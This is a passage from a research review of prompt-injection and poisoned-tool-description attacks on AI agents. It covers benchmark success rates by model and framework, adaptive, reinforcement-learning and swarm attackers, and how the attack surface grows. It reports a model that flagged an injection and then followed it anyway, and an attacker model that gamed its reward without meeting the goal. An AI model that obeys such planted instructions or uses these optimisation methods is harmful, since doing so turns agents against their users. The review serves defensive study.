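The choice of framework made little difference on average. Nine of the twelve configurations had an ASR between 23.4% and 26.1%, and one of the nine was the OpenAI interface without any framework, at 25.3%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to the content of the descriptions:

- AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because the part of it that runs tools rarely completed the outgoing calls. The models still wrote them.
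- Pydantic AI scored 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked 250 runs before the model did anything. Without those runs, its rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is in line with the others.
- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code instead of structured definitions, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that this bypasses safety training based on the structured form.

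The averages don't show how much individual models varied. Llama 4 Maverick's ASR differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine similar configurations, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 did not differ. The median spread was 10.2 points. A developer who has already chosen a model may therefore find some frameworks safer than others, even though no framework is safer for all models.

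Changing how the agent reasons also has a small effect. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard agent loop with one in which the model reviews its progress before each step. Across six types of attack, only some of which used descriptions, the mean ASR fell from 85.0% with the standard loop to 81.7% with the review. In a repeat of the experiment, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently.

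#### Models

The differences between models were far larger. Each row below combines all the frameworks and all 45 scenarios in Shaikh and Montaruli's test.

| Model | Successful attacks / valid runs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
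| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
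| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

The provider's content filter stopped many of Fable 5's runs before the model produced any output, and Shaikh and Montaruli counted these as errors. The filter protected the user in those runs, but we can't tell from them what the model would have done. If all of them had been successful attacks, Fable 5's attack success rate would be 13.5%.

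### One model, several scores

It is tempting to compare the 36.5% average in MCPTox with the 22.9% in the 2026 test and conclude that agents have become safer. The two figures come from different models and different attacks, and one counts intended calls while the other counts calls that a framework sent. Models that appear in more than one benchmark show how much the choice of test matters:

| Model | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench, descriptions only | MCP-TDP | Shaikh and Montaruli, all scenarios |
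|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | 90.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | – | 89.3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 66.9% | 89.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | – | – |

GPT-4o-mini is one of the most vulnerable models in MCPTox and one of the least vulnerable to poisoned descriptions in MCP Security Bench. DeepSeek-R1's scores range from 4% to 90% across benchmarks. Much of that gap must come from differences in the attack texts, the available tools and the user's requests. Whether a benchmark counts intended or executed calls cannot explain it, because the 90% comes from a benchmark that also checked for real effects.

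The same inconsistency appears within a single study. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports a rerun of 60 MCPTox cases on each of three newer models. The ASR was between 36.7% and 48.3%, with gpt-oss-120b the highest. In a second test, the poisoned metadata was designed to substitute a different file for the one the user wanted to commit. The attack succeeded in nine of nine attempts with gpt-oss-120b and eight of nine with the DeepSeek model. The Qwen model, which had followed the poisoned descriptions in at least a third of the MCPTox cases, resisted all nine attempts.

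The scoring method also affects the measured ASR. Birhan and colleagues scored the same six types of attack in two ways. Fixed rules that looked for particular events in the logs gave a mean ASR of 76.7%, while a language model that judged whether the attacker's aim had been met gave 83.3%. For Grok 4.3, the two methods differed by 13 points. Judges can also disagree with each other. When GPT-5.5 rescored the trials from the researchers' main experiment, it agreed with the original judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 84% of them.

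An ASR is therefore most useful for comparing models within one test. A study of agent safety in general, cited in *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), supports this. Across 60,112 evaluations, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the software around the model explained 0.5%.

### Does capability bring vulnerability?

An agent has to do two things for an attack to succeed. It must accept the attacker's instruction, and it must be competent enough to carry it out. If $a$ is the share of cases in which it accepts the instruction, and $b$ is the share of those in which it then succeeds, then

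$$\mathrm{ASR} = a \times b.$$

Suppose a weak model accepts half of all hostile instructions but carries out only 30% of those it accepts. Its ASR is 15%. A stronger model that accepts just as many but carries out 90% of them has an ASR of 45%. If its developer then trains it to accept only 2%, the ASR falls to 1.8%. Greater capability raises $b$, the share of accepted instructions carried out, almost by definition. The dispute is over whether better instruction-following must also raise $a$, the share accepted.

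Competence clearly explains part of the inverse scaling. The main experiment in *COPEX* kept the agent software fixed and changed the model. Two of its attacks used tool descriptions. One made the agent call tools that the task did not need, and the other changed the arguments in the user's request. Each figure below comes from 15 trials.

| Model | Unnecessary calls | Changed arguments |
|---|---|---|
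| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80% | 93% |

The two smallest models never made the unnecessary calls, which fits the idea that weak models are safe because they cannot manage the extra steps. They did change arguments, which takes no extra steps. Among the larger models, capability does not predict the result. Opus 4.7 did best on both attacks, while Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 did worst. The samples are small, and GPT-5.5's rate on the argument attack was 20% instead of 67% in two shorter repeats with five trials each, so only the largest gaps in the table are meaningful.

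A comparison of equally competent models would separate the two factors better. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) comes close, although it tested hostile text in the data a model processes and not in tool descriptions. Among Qwen 2.5 models that got at least 90% of harmless tasks right, the ASR reached 47.0% at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on the harmless tasks, but its ASR was only 27.1%. Two models of similar size and competence can therefore differ a great deal in how readily they accept hostile instructions. (The 14-billion model ran in a compressed form, which may have affected its result.)

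The model families in Shaikh and Montaruli's test provide the strongest evidence that agents don't consistently become more or less vulnerable as models advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of 14.5%, while the later Sonnet 5 had 1.9%. But Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as the older Mistral Large 2, and also more often than the far smaller Ministral 3 14B.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that each developer's investment in safety training is probably the best predictor of resistance. The transcripts offer some support, because they show a change in how Claude models respond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate in MCPTox, at under 3%. Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in 17 of its 530 valid runs. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason. It could still follow instructions, but had become much better at recognising those it should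 not follow. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 wrote that the description contained a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway.

However, no study has isolated the effect of training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much effort each one puts into resisting injection, and the newer Claude models differ from the older ones in many other ways. Shaikh and Montaruli mention that differences in how models split up text and handle long contexts may contribute. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without examples of poisoned descriptions and test both.

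Some of the low rates may reflect incompetence with tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model used the tools when there was no attack, so a model that rarely managed a correct tool call would look resistant. This concern matters most for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B, two older models that outperformed GPT-5.5. Incompetence is a less plausible explanation for Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times.

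Another possible explanation is that some models may have been trained on similar attacks. All models faced the same 45 scenarios, which come from published techniques, so a model might recognise these and still fall for something new. Exposure cannot fully explain the difference, because developers whose models failed 40% of the time had equal access to the techniques. Still, the 0.4% result for Fable 5 covers only known, fixed attacks in conversations with a single user request.

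The *COPEX* results also suggest caution. *COPEX* used scenarios written for the study, and Opus 4.7, the predecessor of Opus 4.8, still made unnecessary calls in 40% of trials. The higher rate might be because the attacks were unfamiliar, or because the model had less reason to object to unnecessary calls, which are less obviously harmful than sending a secret to a stranger.

### Models released since July 2026

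Tests of poisoned descriptions lag behind the release of new models. Shaikh and Montaruli ran theirs in July 2026, and *COPEX* used no newer models. Developers publish figures for later models, but these mostly cover hostile text in the material an agent reads while it works, rather than in tool descriptions.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to an August 2026 update reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The hostile text could arrive in emails, web pages, files, code repositories or tool responses. Sol, the most capable of the three, did slightly worse than the others, but the gap is less than one percentage point, much smaller than the differences between companies in the July test.

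## How does attack success grow with the attacker's effort and capability?

In the July 2026 test by Shaikh and Montaruli, 1.9% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, all of them using fixed texts. A more determined attacker can look at why an attempt failed, change the text and try again, or have an AI model do this. Since 2024, researchers have given test attackers more tries, more feedback and more capable models, and success rates have generally risen.

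Nearly all the experiments below put the attacker's text in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email, a file or a web page. The few that tested jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce prohibited content, put the attack in the user's message. None of the experiments used poisoned tool descriptions.

### Fixed texts

Many of these studies build on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for agents that call tools. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, who later named tool poisoning, helped create it. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe how it works. An agent carries out an ordinary task in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Combining user tasks with attacker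 goals gives more than 900 cases. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment for changes such as a money transfer.

The benchmark includes ready-made attack texts, and an attacker who relies on them gets no feedback. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that fixed texts like these had largely stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. Later attackers all had some way to learn from failed attempts.

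### Human competitors

Human attackers can read an agent's reply and work out why an attack failed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 41 scenarios involved tool use, coding and control of a computer screen. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew what action the agent had to take. They could see the agent's response and revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

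The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of weaknesses to find during the competition, and as a group they did not get noticeably better at finding them.

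That straight line counts every successful attack, even when several different texts break the same scenario, so it is not a curve of attack resistance after *k* attempts (ARR@k). Participants also moved freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues add that real attackers seldom see the victim's conversation, so these rates don't show how often such attacks succeed in practice.

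### Search by language models

An automated attacker can do what the participants did faster. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate attack texts. After each attempt, the model received the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 assigned by a second model, then generated new texts. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.

The researchers used this search and other adaptive methods to attack twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Only eight of the defences were tested with agents on AgentDojo, while the other four were tested against jailbreaks and simpler prompt injections without tools.

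The table below compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the search for two models and three of the defences. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. PIGuard is a small classifier that screens what the agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The median includes only the scenarios where the search eventually succeeded.

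| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test would have made all these set-ups look equally safe. The search revealed differences between them and showed that some defences mainly slowed the attacker down. With MELON, the median number of queries for GPT-5 Mini nearly doubled, but the success rate fell by only four percentage points.

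The search also succeeded more often when the attacking model had information about the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate was 76% when the attacking model had no information about MELON and 95% when it had a full description.

Nasr and colleagues found that the search's success usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people and compared their results with the search's on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of the scenarios within 800 queries, while the participants together broke all 29. That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people tried independently and the search had one run. Three people attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

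The same competition shows how much success rates per attempt and per scenario can differ. In the MELON challenge, only 1.1% of submissions against GPT-5 succeeded at its medium reasoning setting and 2.4% at its low setting, but at least one attacker still succeeded.

### Attackers with access to the model's weights

An attacker who has a copy of the target model can get much richer feedback. A gradient-based attack uses the model's weights to calculate which small changes to a text would make the desired output more likely. Hofer and colleagues compared such an attack with a search in which a language model had access only to the target's responses, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo.

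The richer feedback from gradients did not help. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gradient-based attack succeeded in 23–24% of cases and the language-model search in about 45%. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, the attack did about as well (roughly 33% with random suggestions and 25% with the gradient's, on a subset of tasks). The gradient-based attack was also slower, at about 1.5 hours per run compared with 0.6. They suggest that the effect of changing individual words is too irregular for gradients to guide the attack well.

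The attack texts produced by the gradient method transferred poorly to larger and newer models. Texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B, reused unchanged, succeeded in 25–36% of cases on the larger Qwen3-32B and in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that such attacks transfer poorly between model families. How well the method would work directly on a large open-weight model remains unknown, because Hofer and colleagues ran it only on models with 4 billion parameters.

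### Attackers trained by trial and error

The searches above leave the attacking model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning trains it. The model writes an attack and receives a reward if the attack works, and training adjusts its weights to make similar attacks more likely. RL-Hammer, which Wen and colleagues published in October 2025, trained a small attacker this way, using only whether each attempt had succeeded as feedback. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which were among the strongest models at the time, and attacks developed for one model worked reasonably well on others. Its weakness was that the attacks lacked variety.

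*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a later attacker, AutoInject, that performed about as well as RL-Hammer with fewer queries and much less access to the target's environment. It succeeded in 21.88% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while fixed templates never succeeded. The search by Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against the same model, but the two studies gave their attackers different budgets.

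Nasr and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning. The attacker's score rose gradually against some defences, but against one it stayed low for some time and then jumped once the attacker had found a few partial successes. In one test the attacker learned to raise its score without achieving the goal, so the researchers checked successful attacks by hand. Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red (2026) uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to train the target.

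### Repetition and revision

Some of the gain from extra attempts is plain luck. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attacker who learns from failure can do better than this, because $p$ rises from one attempt to the next. Differences between scenarios make repeated attempts less effective. For example, if a text always works on 2% of scenarios and never on the rest, repeating it doesn't raise the success rate above 2%.

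More generally, suppose that scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, with an average of $\bar p$ across all scenarios. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so averaging it over unequal scenarios gives a lower result than applying it to the average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on what repetition alone can achieve. If an adaptive attack exceeds this bound, revising the text must have helped.

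*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this comparison. Most of its injections come from real websites, where a deployed browser agent encountered them between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers tried each original injection on an agent. If it failed, a checker identified which parts of the attacker's goal were unmet, one language model examined what the agent had done, and another rewrote the injection. The attacker had up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks and could change only its own text. The third column below shows the upper limit for 64 independent repetitions, calculated from the second column.

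| Target | Original injection | Ceiling for repetition alone | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

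For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adaptive attack did far better than repetition could have. GPT-5.5's 0.49% is only five of the 1,024 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 1.1%. Even then, repetition could reach at most about 52%, well below the adaptive attack's 65%. The comparison is less conclusive for the other models. Sonnet 5's result is below its ceiling for repetition, so we can't conclude from these results alone that revision helped against it. That ceiling is generous, however, because it assumes that all 1,024 tasks are equally easy to attack.

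The static scores predict the adaptive ones poorly. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 four times as often as against GPT-5.5, but Sonnet 5 withstood the adaptive attack on 69% of tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-5.5.

Attack success also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. When the goal was to change the agent's answer, the adaptive attack succeeded on 40.57% of tasks with Sonnet 5 and 81.43% with GPT-5.5. When the goal was to change something in an application, such as a file or a message, it succeeded on 7.90% with Sonnet 5 and 28.52% with GPT-5.5, compared with at least 59% for each of the other five agents.

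A second study, *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that the benefit of revising attacks varies greatly between benchmarks. It gave the attacking model a verdict after each attempt (success, partial success, detected or ignored) with an explanation, and compared the model's attacks with each benchmark's own fixed texts. InjecAgent is the older benchmark of hostile tool outputs that the MCPTox researchers also drew on.

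| Target | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, revised | InjecAgent, fixed | InjecAgent, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 64.5% |

On InjecAgent, all four models looked almost equally safe against the fixed texts, but after revision the best and worst differed by 57 percentage points. On AgentDojo, revision raised attack success by only 6 to 15 points. The two benchmarks used different attacking models, with a small one (8 billion parameters) on AgentDojo, and the researchers did not vary the attacker's strength within either benchmark. The larger gains on InjecAgent could therefore be due to the attacker, the benchmark or both.

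They also tried nine attack goals on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.1. Plain instructions fully achieved one goal and the complete method achieved five. None of the five involved a lasting change to files or memory. The test environment automatically approved the agent's requests for permission, which removed a safeguard that a cautious user would have.

### More capable attackers

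Hofer and colleagues tested whether a better model makes a better attacker by comparing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and keeping everything else the same. When the attacker knew the user's exact task, switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 raised the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 36.6% to 44.6%. When the attacker had to write one text that would work across many tasks, the rate rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. Against GPT-5 as the target, the rate rose from 2.8% to 4.5% for known tasks and from 0.4% to 4.7% for the general text.

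Capability therefore mattered most when the attacker knew least about the victim. Someone who publishes a malicious tool usually knows little about the victim, so the description has to work whatever the user asks. Against GPT-5, however, the general texts failed completely in the travel setting, which the researchers had kept out of the attacker's development tasks.

Here too, the average success rate understates how many tasks are vulnerable. The general texts succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.7% of trials, but across four independent runs they succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Attacks on GPT-5 often failed because the agent asked the user a clarifying question instead of acting.

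Part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as attackers may come from refusals rather than skill. Models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks, and GPT-5-mini refused more often than GPT-5. In some cases, the model refused by writing an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

#### Groups of cooperating agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, makes a wider comparison of attackers. The attacker is a group of AI agents that work on the same scenario in parallel, share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. After each query, an agent sees the target's visible response and a numerical score that gives partial credit for a nearly correct call. The group shares a budget of 320 queries per scenario.

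The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood-pressure readings. The attacker's text is in the output of the last tool the agent called, and an attempt succeeds if the agent next makes the tool call the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right arguments. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model might refuse a harmful action just because it is harmful, and they wanted to test whether it would ignore instructions from a source with no authority to give them. They also point out that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to do harm.

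Each figure below is an attack resistance rate (ARR), so lower numbers mean more successful attacks. The first four columns of figures give ARR@150 for four attacking models, and the last gives the strongest attacker's rate after all 320 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
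| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks in 79% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash was the attacker and 31% when Gemini 4 Argon was. Argon was also the only attacker in the table that ever succeeded against Argon. Most of the drop in resistance came with the step to Argon, rather than steadily as the attackers improved, and the three Flash models did about equally well as attackers. Small differences in the table mean little, since Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash in 11% of scenarios there and 17% in a separate set of runs.

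Attack success kept rising with more queries. If Argon had been equally likely to break its own copy on every query, the copy's resistance would have fallen from 87% after 150 queries to $0.87^{320/150}$, or about 74%, after 320. It actually fell to 66%. The same calculation predicts resistance of 8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, close to the observed 6% and 10%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference between 74% and 66% could be chance, but there is no sign of the levelling off that Nasr and colleagues saw in 2025. A developer who stopped testing Argon at 150 queries would have missed more than half of the scenarios that broke by 320.

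Success in one scenario also made later ones easier. For the main results, the attackers started with approaches saved from earlier runs against an older Gemini model. In a side experiment that started with no saved approaches, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 35% of scenarios when Argon could save nothing between them, but in only 5% when it could save whatever had worked. ARR@k counts queries separately for each scenario, so it understates what an attacker can do after practising on other targets.

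More feedback also helped the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker and could read the target's written reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to its own attacks fell from 73% to 61%.

The researchers think skill at prompt injection goes along with general hacking skill. They compared five attackers' results with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Argon scored 87.4% on it and was the best attacker in both comparisons. The relation is weak among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet they were about equally good at attacking.

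#### How far the swarm results reach

The attacker's job was easier than it would be against a real product. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that normally protect the Gemini models. The attacker could also query the same target in the same situation hundreds of times, whereas a real service might notice and block the repeated queries. A target that agrees to record someone's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password.

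A smaller experiment in the study suggests that these conditions matter a great deal. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, which have harmful goals, with the product's normal defences on and about 25 queries per scenario. It succeeded in six (7.5%). In the main set-up, the same attacker succeeded against the same model in 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The defences, the goals and the number of queries all changed at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

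### The gap between attacker and target

As models improve, both attackers and targets become more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how these two trends combine by testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, though only on jailbreaks. They removed the attacking models' safety training so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

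More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. What predicted success was the gap between them. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and for each target the researchers fitted a line of the form

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}} = \alpha\,\delta+\beta.$$

This relationship forms an S-shaped curve when plotted as a success rate. The median fit had $\alpha$ = 1.73 and $\beta$ = −0.79. With those values, an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on 9% of requests against a target that scores 80%. The success rate would be 68% if the two swapped roles and 31% if their scores were equal.

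The DeepMind results partly fit this pattern. Within 150 queries, weaker attackers broke Argon in at most 8% of scenarios, and an equally capable attacker broke it in 13%. But even the weakest attacker broke Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in more than 90% of scenarios, although these models do well on standard capability tests. Panfilov and colleagues found the opposite exception: four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. A capability gap can therefore predict success only among targets with similar safety training. This is consistent with the differences between developers in tests of poisoned tool descriptions.

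Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers would become less effective as models overtook them. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks stored from the Gray Swan competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is consistent with the forecast, but the stored attacks were only replayed, so the result does not show how well the same people would do if they could revise their attacks against the new models.

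### Is there a scaling law for tool descriptions?

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts results at untested levels of effort or capability. The line fitted by Panfilov and colleagues comes close to this. They fitted it to one family of targets, Qwen2.5, and found that it matched results for newer commercial models that they had left out of the fit. Other research they cite found that jailbreak success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Such a law can arise even when $1-(1-p)^k$ holds for every individual request, provided that the requests differ widely in difficulty. Attacks on the easy requests succeed early, and attacks on the many harder ones continue to succeed slowly as attempts increase.

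None of the studies cited here fits a scaling law to attacks through tool descriptions. For tool outputs, the DeepMind table covers four attackers from one company, and most of the improvement comes in a single step. DeepMind fits no curve to these results. Chen and colleagues report only the start and end points of their 64 attempts on web pages.

The results for tool outputs may not hold for tool descriptions, for which comparable results are lacking. In most of the experiments above, the attacker saw how the target responded to each version of the text in the same situation it was attacking. A tool's publisher does not normally see users' conversations, and learns little from a failed description unless the agent calls the tool. This should make success grow more slowly with effort. But an attacker can test descriptions privately on a popular agent, and descriptions developed against stand-ins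 for the target have already worked well for getting agents to choose a particular tool. A description can also reach many users at once, so even a low success rate per user could produce many victims.

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring ARR@k for poisoned tool descriptions across attackers of several strengths, with and without feedback from the target.

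## How is the attack surface growing, and what has been seen in real use?

A poisoned tool description can harm only the agents that read it, and agents now read descriptions from many unknown developers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026, with the oldest entries dating from September 2025. Developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of 28 July. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise in downloads during the year, and Anthropic lists more than 950 servers in its directory for Claude. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. None of these figures measures how many servers a typical agent has connected.

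Besides the growth in numbers, agents are reading more kinds of text about each tool, keeping more of it between conversations, and taking text from other agents and from websites that offer their own tools.

### Why one untrusted server affects every tool

A server usually provides several tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found 2,766 tools across 195 working servers, with a median of 8 per server and a maximum of 300.

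Suppose a user has connected five trusted servers with eight tools each, and then adds an untrusted server with a single tool. Through shadowing, the new tool's description can influence how the agent uses any of the 40 trusted tools, so adding it creates 40 possible routes of attack. In general, $u$ untrusted tools and $t$ trusted ones give $u \times t$ such routes.

The number of routes grows faster than the number of servers. If each of $n$ servers independently has a probability $q$ of being hostile, the expected number of pairs in which a hostile server shares a context with some other server is

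$$q\,n(n-1).$$

With a hypothetical $q$ of 1%, five servers give 0.2 such pairs and fifty give 24.5, over a hundred times as many. The chance that at least one server is hostile, $1-(1-q)^n$, rises from about 5% to 39%.

These counts measure opportunities for attack, most of which would not lead to a useful one. A host that retrieves only a few tools per request keeps many descriptions apart, and an attacker gains little by hijacking a tool such as a unit converter. The combination of tools matters more than the number. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote on its blog in March 2026 that risk is a property of the session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. They used Simon Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent is open to data theft when it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send information out.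 A tool that searches emails may be harmless until the user adds another that can post to the web. In one demonstration the maintainers cite, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine, and the attacker had to supply only the text of the event.

### The places where text can enter

Shaikh and Montaruli sort attacks on MCP into 25 classes. They separate two classes if the text enters at a different point or if it works for a different reason, so several classes can share one entry point. Their broadest division is between text that arrives while the agent is discovering its tools, before it processes any task, and text that arrives while the agent is working. The entry points reduce to a handful:

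| Where the text sits | When it reaches the model | Who can usually write it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, argument schemas and annotations | Before the task | The server's publisher |
| Tool outputs | After a call | The publisher, or anyone whose text the tool fetches |
| Notifications and partial results | During the task | The publisher |
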